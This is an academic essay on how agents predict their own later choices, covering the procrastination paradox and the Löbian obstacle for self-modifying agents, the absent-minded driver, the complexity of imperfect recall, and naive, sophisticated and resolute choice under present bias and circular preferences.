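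Tossing a coin doesn't help. Whatever the agent expects to do tomorrow, it can press then. So if it predicts its choices correctly and acts on those predictions, waiting until tomorrow must be worth at least tomorrow's payoff for pressing. That payoff is larger than today's, so the agent always waits. But then it never presses, so waiting is worth nothing.

Philosophers know this pattern from Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. Bacon (2011) uses a similar rule to construct a series of choices in which no sequence of acts earns the reward at every step. Bacon concludes that rationality may require something of an agent at each point without requiring it at all points together.

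A deadline would remove the problem, since the agent would wait until the last day and press then. Being willing to settle for slightly less than the best would also remove it. If the agent presses as soon as further delay could add no more than 0.01, it will wait through day 6 and press on day 7, for about 9.99. It can predict this correctly from the start, whereas an agent that insists on every possible gain cannot make any correct prediction about when it will press.

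### The procrastination paradox

A related failure arises when delay brings no gain. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an artificial agent whose goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next moment, running the same program. By default it presses the button, but it may wait if it can prove that waiting is at least as good.

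The agent reasons that at the next moment, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If its later self has a proof, the agent takes the proved statement to be true and infers that the button will still get pressed at some point. In either case, it concludes that waiting now is at least as good as pressing now, so it waits. The same argument works at every later moment, and the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

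Unlike the agent that gains by delay, this one could correctly predict its own choice. "I will press on Friday" could be correct, since the agent loses nothing by waiting until Friday and gains nothing by waiting longer. Instead, it wrongly predicts that it will press eventually, because it has accepted a bad proof. The proof at each moment relies on a proof at the next, and the agent never has any other reason to expect that it will press.

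This is possible because the agent completely trusts a later self that uses the same rules of proof. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows what is wrong with such trust. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself. A system that trusted itself in this way about every statement could therefore prove anything, including that waiting forever gets the button pressed.

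An agent that reasons in an ordinary mathematical system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has no such self-trust. It cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. But for the same reason, it cannot approve a harmless change to its own program that keeps the same rules of proof. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares think a good solution must allow the harmless change without bringing back the endless delay.

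They discuss two partial solutions. In one, the agent starts with a strong system and moves to a slightly weaker one at each change, and each system trusts only the next one in the chain. Like a finite horizon, this works because the chain has an end from which to reason backwards. With seven levels above the weakest, the agent can justify seven changes but not an eighth.

The other solution lets the chain go on forever but limits what each system trusts the next about. The trust covers only claims that, if false, would be refuted at some definite time, such as "the machine never destroys the world". It excludes the claim that the button will be pressed eventually, because no amount of waiting can refute it. To bring the agent's goals within the limit, Fallenstein and Soares discount later rewards so that the total beyond any date is bounded, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the date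 moves later. Such payoffs are also continuous at infinity, so the same restriction on how much the distant future can matter helps with both problems.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless chains of unlimited trust, meaning infinite series of theories of arithmetic in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. Such theories can have only "nonstandard" models, which are interpretations that include extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. So even if the theories contain no contradiction, they cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. In the button example, a theory might imply that the press happens on some day, but on none of the days one could reach by counting.

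The paradox does not depend on proofs being certain. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to use probabilities instead has nearly the same problem.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting causes a different problem, even when only two choices remain. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that the junctions will look the same and that he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

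He therefore has to follow the same rule at both. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. If he continues with probability *q* at each junction, his expected payoff is

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. (Randomising can be strictly better only for an agent that may pass through the same situation twice without knowing it. Otherwise, some deterministic plan is always at least as good, as the mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957.)

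The driver cannot find this plan by backward induction, because he can't choose an act for the last junction without choosing the same act for the first. At each junction he must also form a belief about where he is, and that belief depends on his plan. Suppose he makes nine trips with q = 2/3 and the results match the probabilities. He takes the first exit on three trips, gets home on two and reaches the motel on four. He stops to think at the first junction nine times and at the second six times, so whenever he stops, he should be 3/5 sure that he is at the first.

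Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that, given that belief, the driver can keep to his plan without inconsistency. At a junction he controls only what he does there, so he should treat his choice at the other junction as fixed. He also knows that the same reasoning applies at both junctions.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now yields 4 if he is at the second junction, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. Continuing from the second yields 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

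| Chance of continuing at the other junction | Belief that this is the first | Value of exiting | Value of continuing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | continue |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 | continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | tie |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | exit |

At any other value of *q*, the driver has a reason to act differently than he predicts. The only stable prediction here is therefore that he will follow the best plan.

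The 1.6 is higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, even though he knew then that he would reach a junction and has learned nothing since. The difference arises because the 1.6 is an average over junctions instead of trips, so trips that pass two junctions, which end at home or at the motel, count twice. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) find that probabilities can also shift without new information in other problems of imperfect recall.

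Piccione and Rubinstein considered this assumption in their original paper but were not convinced that it was the only reasonable one. Suppose the driver thinks that whatever rule he adopts now will also govern the next junction, if there is one. If he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first junction, he would prefer to continue with probability 1/3. But changing his plan also changes his belief, and the two are consistent only when he continues with probability 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, why a driver should believe that changing his act now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

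In another version of the example, the driver uses a computer program to work out his rule. Each time he uses it, the program gives him the option of replacing it with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. A driver who otherwise expects to follow the 2/3 rule would accept some of these replacements. He sees a reason to change the program that chooses his acts, even though he has no reason to change any single act.

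Even so, a driver who continues with probability 4/9 earns an average of only 32/27 per trip, or about 1.19, which is less than a driver who keeps to 2/3 earns. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves accept that the right standard is commitment to the plan that was best in advance. They disagree with Aumann, Hart and Perry over whether a driver who reconsiders at the junction must arrive at that plan.

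Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. This version also has a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the exiting agent acts second and gets home, so the solution is worth 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the real driver cannot use this solution because he cannot know which agent he is.

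### Stable plans that are not the best

If a plan is the best available, changing a single act cannot improve it when the other choices are held fixed and beliefs are based on how often each junction comes up. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this in general, and the driver's payoffs show why it is true. At a given *q*, continuing is worth (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) more than exiting. Multiplying this difference by the average number of junctions the driver reaches per trip, 1 + q, gives 4 − 6q, the rate at which the value of the whole plan, 4q − 3q², rises as *q* increases. If changing a single act helped, making the new act slightly more likely at both junctions would also help, so the plan would not be the best.

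A stable plan is not always the best one. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and then chooses again. Choosing left twice gives a payoff of 1, choosing right twice gives 2, and choosing one of each gives 0. If the agent expects to choose left both times, changing either choice alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0, so the plan is stable even though it gives only half the best payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein have an example with this structure. An agent that remembered its first choice would choose right both times, because it could foresee at the start that after choosing right once it would do so again. The forgetful agent can respond only to what it believes it did, and that belief comes from the plan.

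This prediction is self-confirming, like "never act" in the endless plan, but it arises with only two steps. The agent would again have to change two choices at once to see the improvement. It could do that at a planning stage before the first choice, as the driver can in the bar.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares the best plan with two kinds of stable plan. To test for the weaker kind, called a "causal equilibrium" here, the agent considers changing its act at one moment while holding all its other acts fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend. This test is based on causal decision theory, in which changing an act now does not cause changes at other moments. To test for the stronger kind, called an "evidential equilibrium" here, the agent treats a change now as a change at every moment it cannot distinguish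 from this one. This test is based on evidential decision theory, in which the agent's present act is evidence of what it does at those other moments.

Both kinds lead the driver to 2/3, provided that each uses suitable beliefs. The evidential driver must give each trip equal weight, however many junctions it passes, which makes his calculation at the junction the same as the one in the bar. If he counts junctions and also thinks he is choosing for the rest of the trip, he gets Piccione and Rubinstein's 4/9.

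Tewolde and colleagues show that the two kinds can come apart in a problem where the agent may twice face a choice between acts L, C and R without knowing which time it is, and then choose between X and Y. The value of a plan is

5 · l · r · x + r · y,

where each small letter is the probability of the corresponding act. The table compares three plans.

| Plan | Value | Stable if one act changes | Stable if all indistinguishable acts change together |
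|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | yes | no |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

The payoff of 5 requires an L followed by an R, so an agent that expects to choose C every time cannot reach it with one change. If the agent thinks of itself as changing its rule at both moments, it finds the mixture of L and R. But an agent that always chooses R and then Y would also have to change its rule at the later choice, and neither test covers that change. In general, every best plan is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium, but a plan can pass either test without being the best.

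### How hard it is to find a good plan

An agent with perfect recall can find its best plan in a time that grows moderately with the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall, deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge range of problems that have no known fast solution. This holds even if the agent can make at most three moves and cannot tell its choice nodes apart. Under a standard assumption about computation, there is also no fast method for getting as close as one likes to the best value.

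*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) distinguishes an agent that has forgotten an earlier act from one that is absent-minded, meaning it cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before. The problem is hard for both, so absent-mindedness is not the only cause of the difficulty.

Causal equilibria are easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they are exactly the plans that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning that no small shift in the probabilities at one kind of situation improves the value at a positive rate. An agent can look for such a plan by starting with any plan and repeatedly moving the probabilities in the direction that raises the value fastest. For a broad class of problems that includes the absent-minded driver, the search is complete for the complexity class CLS. It is therefore as hard as the hardest problems that this sort of local improvement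 can solve, and computer scientists do not expect to find a method that is always fast. Requiring the causal equilibrium to be above a given value makes the problem NP-hard again.

A problem with a single agent always has at least one equilibrium of each kind, because a best plan exists and passes both tests. This is not guaranteed when several forgetful players have different goals. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that if players randomise afresh at each choice, such games may have no equilibrium, and the usual ordering of stronger and weaker equilibria no longer holds.

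These results also apply to agents that do not forget in the ordinary sense. Tewolde and colleagues mention copies of one program that run on many phones and cannot share information during the day. Each copy acts without knowing what the others have done, just as the driver does not know what he did at an earlier junction. If the program's designer wants to learn which content users like, the best rule is for each copy to choose content at random, since having them all show the same thing would not help. A copy that considers changing only its own act, while the others stay fixed, may find no improvement even when a different rule for all of them would be better.

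## When later preferences differ: naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that remembers everything and whose preferences stay the same can usually predict its later choices by asking what it now wants itself to do. In a finite problem, its later self has the same aims and will carry out the plan. This method fails if the agent's preferences will change. In the two-step plan, a later self that values the prize at only 0.5 refuses to finish, so the agent loses 1 by starting and gains nothing. To avoid that loss, the agent has to predict its later preferences as well as the results of its acts.

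### Plans that a later self will not follow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan for using up a fixed stock of goods will keep to it if they can reconsider at any time and nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that people will generally abandon such plans.

The reason is how they discount the future. At date τ, Strotz's consumer wants to maximise

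Σ λ(t − τ) · u(cₜ),

where cₜ is the amount consumed at date *t*, u(cₜ) is the enjoyment it brings, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. (Strotz treats time as continuous, so he uses an integral.) As time passes, the later dates get closer and their weights change. If the weights of two dates change in different proportions, so does the best way of dividing goods between them.

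Suppose the consumer has 12 units of food for three days. The current day always has a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of 1/2. Enjoyment is the logarithm of the amount eaten, so it is best to divide the food in proportion to the weights. On the first day, the best plan is to eat 6, 3 and 3 units. On the second day, 6 units remain, but that day now has a weight of 1 while the third still has 1/2, so the consumer eats 4 and leaves 2.

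Strotz shows that the consumer is sure to keep confirming the plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and a stock of 14, for example, the plan is 8, 4 and 2. On the second day the consumer has 6 units left and divides them into 4 and 2, as planned.

Strotz calls a consumer who never notices the inconsistency a "spendthrift". One who does notice may "precommit", which means binding himself in advance. In the first example, he would give up to 0.35 of his 12 units to have someone lock away equal shares for the last two days. Strotz's other examples are savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thinks people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are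 unsure, they will also give something up to keep their options open.

Strotz proposes that a consumer who cannot bind himself should use "consistent planning" and choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Planning this way does not always change what he does. In the first example, a consumer who foresees that he will divide the last 6 units into 4 and 2 still does best to eat 6 on the first day.

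Foresight matters more to the "potential addict", whom Hammond described in a 1976 paper on changing tastes. He would most like to try a drug once and stop, and he would rather abstain than become addicted. But once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to continue. Suppose that, before he starts, he values trying and stopping at 2, abstaining at 0 and addiction at −10. His decision tree includes trying and stopping, but he will not stop once he has tried the drug, so he should abstain.

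### What each agent predicts

The naive agent expects its later selves to share its present preferences, so it sets *s* to 1 for the later acts it now thinks best. The sophisticated agent works out what its later selves will choose, given their preferences and predictions, and sets *s* to 1 for those acts. A partly naive agent knows that its preferences will change but underestimates by how much.

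The naive addict tries the drug, expecting an outcome worth 2, but gets one worth −10. The sophisticated addict abstains. Both have the same preferences at every stage and reason correctly from their predictions.

Neither the naive nor the sophisticated agent makes the stopping assumption, and in the two-step plan all three kinds of agent behave differently.

| Agent | Later self values the prize at 5 | Later self values the prize at 0.5 |
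|---|---|---|
| Naive | starts, gains 3 | starts, loses 1 |
| Sophisticated | starts, gains 3 | does not start |
| Stopping | does not start | does not start |

In the last column the stopping agent avoids a loss, but only by luck, since it would have refused no matter what its later self wanted. Expecting to do nothing later does not always make an agent cautious. A potential addict who expects to do nothing after the first dose will take it, because trying the drug and then stopping is his favourite outcome. He makes the same mistake as the naive addict, who expects to follow his plan, because the plan here is to stop after the first dose.

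### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, studied a person who must do something exactly once before a deadline. On each date she chooses only whether to do it now or wait. Her preferences at date *t* are

uₜ + β(uₜ₊₁ + uₜ₊₂ + …),

where u is her utility at each date and β, between 0 and 1, measures her bias towards the present. (The full model also has an ordinary discount factor, which they set to 1 here.) With β = 1/2, anything later counts half as much as it would today, but all later dates count equally. A cost of 10 next week therefore looks smaller than a cost of 6 now, though a month earlier she would have preferred the 6.

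In the first example, a person has to spend one of four Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. A person with no present bias would write it on the first Saturday, when the film she misses is worth least.

A naive person with β = 1/2 predicts at each date that she will write the report on the future Saturday with the smallest loss. A sophisticated person predicts her choices by backward induction. On the third Saturday, writing would mean a loss of 8 and waiting a discounted loss of 13/2 = 6.5, so she would wait. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing on the fourth, which again counts as a loss of 6.5. Writing on the second Saturday would mean a loss of only 5, so she would write then.

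| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, naive prediction | Naive choice | Cost of waiting, sophisticated prediction | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | waits | 2.5 | waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | waits | 6.5 | writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | waits | 6.5 | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | – | must write | – | would have to write |

So the naive person writes the report on the fourth Saturday and the sophisticated person writes it on the second, as O'Donoghue and Rabin also find. On the first Saturday, both put it off and predict that they will write it the next week, but only the sophisticated person does.

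In the second example, she has a coupon for one film, so the same numbers are now rewards. A person with no present bias would wait for the best film, worth 13.

| Saturday | Value of going now | Value of waiting, naive prediction | Naive choice | Value of waiting, sophisticated prediction | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | waits | 2.5 | goes |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | waits | 4 | would go |
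| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | goes | 6.5 | would go |
| 4 | 13 | – | would have to go | – | would have to go |

The sophisticated person knows that she would give in on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second is therefore worth only 8/2 = 4, so she would go then. That makes waiting on the first worth only 5/2 = 2.5, so she goes that day and sees the worst film. The naive person waits until the third Saturday because she wrongly expects to hold out for the best film. These dates also match the paper's.

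O'Donoghue and Rabin judge who does better from the viewpoint of an earlier date, when the person has nothing to decide and weighs all four Saturdays equally. By that standard, the sophisticated person does better than the naive one with the report, giving up 5 instead of 13, but worse with the film, gaining 3 instead of 8.

A stopping agent with the same bias does better at the report than either the naive or the sophisticated person. It expects to do nothing until the deadline forces it to write, so on the first Saturday it compares a cost of 3 now with a discounted cost of 6.5 at the deadline, and writes immediately. With the coupon, it waits until the third Saturday to go, like the naive person.

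### When a small bias does great harm

Over many dates, even a slight bias can lead to a large loss. Suppose there are twenty dates, the cost or reward starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent each date, and β = 0.9. From the person's present point of view, waiting one date multiplies the amount by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and waiting two dates multiplies it by 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.089.

| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
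|---|---|---|---|
| Cost paid | 1 | 6.12 | 1.1 |
| Reward received | 6.12 | 5.56 | 1 |

The naive person postpones the cost nineteen times, each time expecting to pay it on the next date. The sophisticated person will accept a delay of one date but not of two, so she pays on the second date. She takes the reward on the first date. She knows that she would take it on the nineteenth date instead of waiting for the twentieth, so she would take it on the eighteenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date.

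O'Donoghue and Rabin also conclude that, in their general model with an upper limit on costs and rewards, a slight bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. They prove that sophisticated people never do worse than naive ones when costs are immediate. When rewards are immediate, either group may do better, because a sophisticated person who acts early may avoid a later temptation that carries a large delayed cost.

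Sophisticated people can act earlier than someone with no bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The delayed rewards are 12, 18 and 18, and the immediate costs are 3, 8 and 13. A student with no bias would write on Saturday, which has the highest net value, 10. But a sophisticated student with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday she would postpone the paper to Sunday. On Friday, she values writing that day at 12/2 − 3 = 3 and writing on Sunday at (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5, so she writes on Friday. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, gives a similar example in which a library fine rises from $10 to $15 to $25. A naive borrower with the same bias pays $25, while a sophisticated one pays $10 at once because she knows she would otherwise delay until the fine reached $25.

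### Underestimating one's bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that people are partly sophisticated and partly naive about their later choices. People pay for clinics and savings clubs that restrict those choices, which a fully naive person would see no reason to do. But they also keep expecting to have the willpower tomorrow that they lack today.

One way to model this is to assume that the person expects her later selves to have a bias of *b*, when their true bias is 1/2. She uses *b* to predict their choices by backward induction. She is sophisticated if *b* is 1/2 and naive if it is 1. This model gives the following results for the four Saturdays.

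| Bias she expects (*b*) | Writes the report on | Uses the coupon on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 1 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | Saturday 1 | Saturday 3 |
| 0.625 to 1 | Saturday 4 | Saturday 3 |

Small errors have no effect, but beyond a threshold she behaves as if she were fully naive. In the narrow middle range, two errors together lead her to write the report on the best date. She expects that if she waits, she will put it off again on the second Saturday and write it on the third, at a cost of 8/2 = 4. Writing it immediately costs 3, so she does that.

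Partial naivety can also lead a person to give up a good option for a better one that she will never carry out. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, find that extra options can make a person procrastinate when she otherwise would not. Suppose she can do a small task today, which takes effort of 1 and brings a benefit of 4 later, or a large task tomorrow, which takes effort of 6 and brings a benefit of 10 later, but not both. With β = 1/2, she halves all later effort and benefits. The small task is worth 4/2 − 1 = 1 to her today, so she would do it if it were the only option. But the large task is worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2, so she skips the small one if she expects to do the large one. Tomorrow the large task will be worth 10/2 − 6 = −1, and she will do neither. She makes this mistake whenever she expects tomorrow's β to be at least 0.6.

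These predictions all start from a last date. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020) consider problems without one in *Recursive Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. They note that technical difficulties in Strotz's model rule out a recursive formula, in which the value of a choice depends on the value of the next. They avoid these difficulties by assuming that the person can resist temptation but loses some utility by doing so.

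### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent can also work against itself even if its preferences never change. Suppose a man compares flats by price, light and quiet, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. He may prefer Y to X because it is cheaper and quieter, Z to Y because it is cheaper and brighter, and X to Z because it is brighter and quieter. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes 100 options arranged in a circle, each better than the one before it on 99 of 100 points.

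Philosophers have long used the "money pump" to argue that such preferences are irrational. The man has flat X, and a dealer offers him Y in exchange for X and a small fee, then Z for Y and a second fee, and finally X for Z and a third fee. If the man accepts each offer because he prefers the new flat, he ends up with X again and has paid three fees. He makes the stopping assumption every time, because he compares each new flat with the old one as if no further trade would follow.

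Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a person who sees what is coming may well refuse to trade. Rabinowicz checks this reply by backward induction, assuming that the fees are too small to reverse any of the man's preferences between flats. At the last offer, he would swap Z for X. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with X and three fees paid, while refusing it would leave him with Y and one fee paid. He prefers Y, so he would refuse. This means he can expect to keep Y if he accepts the first offer, and he accepts because he prefers Y to X. Schick is therefore right that foresight stops the pump, though only after the first trade.

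Rabinowicz then found a money pump that works even if the man foresees his later choices. The dealer still makes three offers, but if the man refuses one, the dealer repeats it at the next stage. The result depends only on how many trades the man makes.

| Trades in total | Flat at the end | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | 0 |
| 1 | Y | 1 |
| 2 | Z | 2 |
| 3 | X | 3 |

The man prefers each row to the one above it, but he also prefers the first row to the last. At the final stage, he will accept whatever trade is offered. He knows this at the second stage, so he predicts that accepting will lead to one more trade in total than refusing, and he accepts. He accepts at the first stage for the same reason. He therefore makes all three trades and pays three fees for nothing, even though he predicted his own choices correctly throughout.

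### How much the agent must trust its later self

To escape the original pump, the man needs to predict at the second offer that he would accept the third, because he would still be acting on the preferences that make the pump possible. If he instead expects to be content with Z, he will accept the second offer and then the third.

A common objection to backward induction is that the agent would reach some choices only by departing from it, and an agent that has departed once may have no reason to trust itself to follow it later. In the original pump, only the third offer requires such a departure to reach, and no choice follows it, so the man has to trust only that he would then take the flat he prefers. In longer pumps, he has to keep trusting himself after several departures. Rabinowicz thinks that a man with a firm initial conviction might keep it after a few departures if he could regard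 them as isolated mistakes.

The persistent pump requires weaker assumptions about the man's later choices. If he expects to make the same number of later trades whatever he does now, accepting the present offer moves him down exactly one row, and he always prefers the next row down. This holds whether or not the later trades would be rational.

Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, makes this point about a series of bets against someone who expects to reason badly later. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she will be brainwashed by tomorrow. If she is, her confidence in some claim will fall to 1/2, though she now thinks the claim's probability in that case is 3/4. A bookmaker offers her two bets today. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if her confidence falls. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, but the bookmaker refunds the 15 if her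 confidence does not fall. If it does fall, he will offer tomorrow to buy back the second bet for 10.

Each offer is fair by her probabilities at the time, so a small bonus will persuade her to accept it. But apart from the bonuses, the bets together lose her 1 whatever happens. If her confidence stays up, she loses 1 on the first bet and breaks even on the second. If it falls, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 by selling for 10 what she bought for 15.

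Refusing today's bets does not protect her if the bookmaker will still be ready tomorrow to offer her 10 for a promise to pay 20 if the claim is true. By her present probabilities, accepting would lose her 5 on average, and there is a 1/5 chance that she will be able to accept, so she can already expect to lose 1. Today's bets only replace this average loss with a certain one.

Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation does not by itself make a person irrational, since someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason to distrust her later opinions. Isaac Levi goes further, arguing that the agent never chooses an option that is worse than another it has. At the first offer, it can only predict its later choices and cannot make them, so "refuse everything" is not one of its options. Levi regards its loss as a kind of tax on its preferences. Rabinowicz replies with a modified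 example in which the agent could decide on all the trades together but doesn't, so it has the better option and still loses. In his view, the pumps show that people who decide one thing at a time have a practical reason to avoid such preferences, but not that the preferences are irrational in themselves.

### Resolute choice and wise choice

Edward McClennen argued in a 1990 book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, that sophisticated agents give up too much. His resolute agent looks at every outcome it could reach by some plan, picks an acceptable one, and carries out the plan that leads to it. The resolute addict tries the drug once and stops. The man with the flats might decide to trade twice, refuse the third offer and keep Z.

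When an agent's preferences form a circle, resolute choice requires that at least one option in the circle be acceptable, since otherwise the agent has no plan to stick to. Rabinowicz calls a circle "benign" if it contains an acceptable option and "vicious" if it does not. McClennen assumes that every circle is benign.

The resolute agent and the naive agent both predict that they will complete the plan they now think best. The naive agent predicts this only because it falsely believes that its preferences will stay the same. The resolute agent relies on its ability to keep a commitment, so its prediction is true if it has that ability.

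Rabinowicz proposes a compromise that he calls "wise" choice. The agent predicts which plans it would carry out if it adopted them, and chooses the best of those. An agent whose resolutions don't influence its later choices will often choose as a sophisticated agent does. An agent with strong self-control will have more plans to choose from.

Chances fit into this easily. If the potential addict thinks he would stop with probability *p* after resolving to, starting is worth

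2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10.

He should start only if *p* exceeds 5/6. The naive addict assumes that *p* is 1, and the sophisticated addict would be right to set it at 0 if resolutions never affected what he did. Under wise choice, *p* is a fact about the particular agent, which he could estimate from evidence such as how often he has kept similar resolutions.

Even a little self-control can be worth a lot. In the example of twenty growing rewards, the sophisticated person takes 1 on the first date because she predicts that she would give in on later dates. But if she could trust herself to resist on the nineteenth date, she would willingly wait on every date before it. Resisting would mean giving up 5.56 for a later reward of 6.12, which she would value on that date at 0.9 × 6.12 = 5.50, a loss of about 1 per cent. She would then end up with 6.12 instead of 1.

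### Why follow a plan one no longer prefers?

When the time comes to stop, however, the addict who has tried the drug prefers to take more. He has already had whatever benefit the resolution was meant to bring and now sees stopping as a loss, so he needs a reason to stop.

McClennen answers that adopting a plan changes what a resolute agent prefers. After two trades, the man with the flats has been led by his plan to prefer keeping Z to getting X back. But if his preferences have changed, keeping Z no longer goes against them, and a sophisticated agent that foresaw the change would make the same plan. If they have not changed, McClennen's answer gives him no reason to refuse the third trade.

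McClennen also attacks separability, his name for an assumption behind the objection. Under separability, an agent must treat each choice as if it were the first in the tree, and earlier decisions count only as facts about the agent's situation. According to Adrian Piper's book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen points out that commitment to a plan then has no meaning, because each later self has to approve the plan afresh. This shows that the objection depends on separability, but not that separability is false.

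Another reply is that resolute agents do better, but that depends on whose preferences define "better". Strotz compares a person over time to a line of brothers, each of whom controls the family estate until he dies and the next takes over, and he doubts that any one of them can speak for them all. He would trust people to make binding decisions about later years if the commitment started at least a couple of years ahead, because nobody is better placed to compare those years and no immediate pleasure distorts the comparison. O'Donoghue and Rabin's imaginary earlier date serves a similar purpose. The plan can be better by either standard, but the later self may not accept that standard.

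Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the case for resisting temptation fails if actions are judged rational by the agent's preferences among outcomes. She would judge them by the agent's more basic desires instead. A tempted person's preferences may misrepresent those desires, as when someone who wants above all to be healthy briefly prefers another drink. Resisting is then rational because it serves the person's basic desires, and in most cases no special argument for keeping plans is needed. But this reasoning does not show that an addict should resist if the addict's basic desires have changed too.

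Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, offers a reason for keeping to the plan that the later self could accept. He explains willpower as bargaining between present and future selves, in which people predict their later choices partly from their present one. Giving in today may therefore harm a person beyond the immediate loss, because it makes her expect to give in again. This reason applies only when similar choices lie ahead.

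Rabinowicz accepts the objection. He argues that what it is rational to do at a given moment depends on one's beliefs and values at that moment. The ability to keep resolutions is desirable and can be trained, but someone who lacks it is not irrational for choosing accordingly. He compares the agent to a couple who share their savings but decide separately. Suppose the wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A dealer who charges a fee for each trade can give her Y for X, then give him Z for Y, and then give her X for Z. The couple end up where they started, minus three fees, although neither of them has circular preferences or makes a foolish trade. They would do well to coordinate, but neither spouse's choices are irrational.

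The comparison is less convincing for a single agent that could coordinate with its later selves but fails to. For an agent that can't coordinate with them, Rabinowicz's position seems right. Wise choice is then the better rule to follow, because under it an agent resolves on a plan only if it would carry the plan out.

If we rationally choose plans, as Pollock argues with his haulage example, the objection is mistaken because it depends on whether the next act at each step is best by itself. But *Against Optimality* does not require the agent to find the best plan, because there usually isn't one. If a robot's plan to take a document to one office is better than its plan to take it to another, adding "then recharge the battery" to the second plan can reverse the ranking, and adding the same step to the first can reverse it again.

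No agent could work out a complete plan for its whole life, because even with only 300 yes-or-no facts to consider, the plan would have to cover about 10⁹⁰ situations. Pollock instead has the agent make small plans and combine those it has adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan". The agent judges a change to its plans by whether it raises the expected value of the master plan as a whole.

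This helps an agent with stable preferences who would otherwise reject a step because it brings no benefit by itself. It also lets the man with the flats see that after three trades he would be back at X and have paid three fees, although this knowledge protects him from a persistent dealer only if he will carry out a plan to refuse. But Pollock also wants agents to revise their plans when their beliefs or goals change. After the first dose, the addict has a new goal. If he then compares a master plan that includes stopping with one that includes another dose, he will rank the second higher by the values he has at that point.

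## When the present choice changes the prediction of later ones

An act can influence a later choice by changing the later self's options, information or motives, as the addict's first dose does. The reminder in the two-step plan does this too, and makes the agent more likely to finish.

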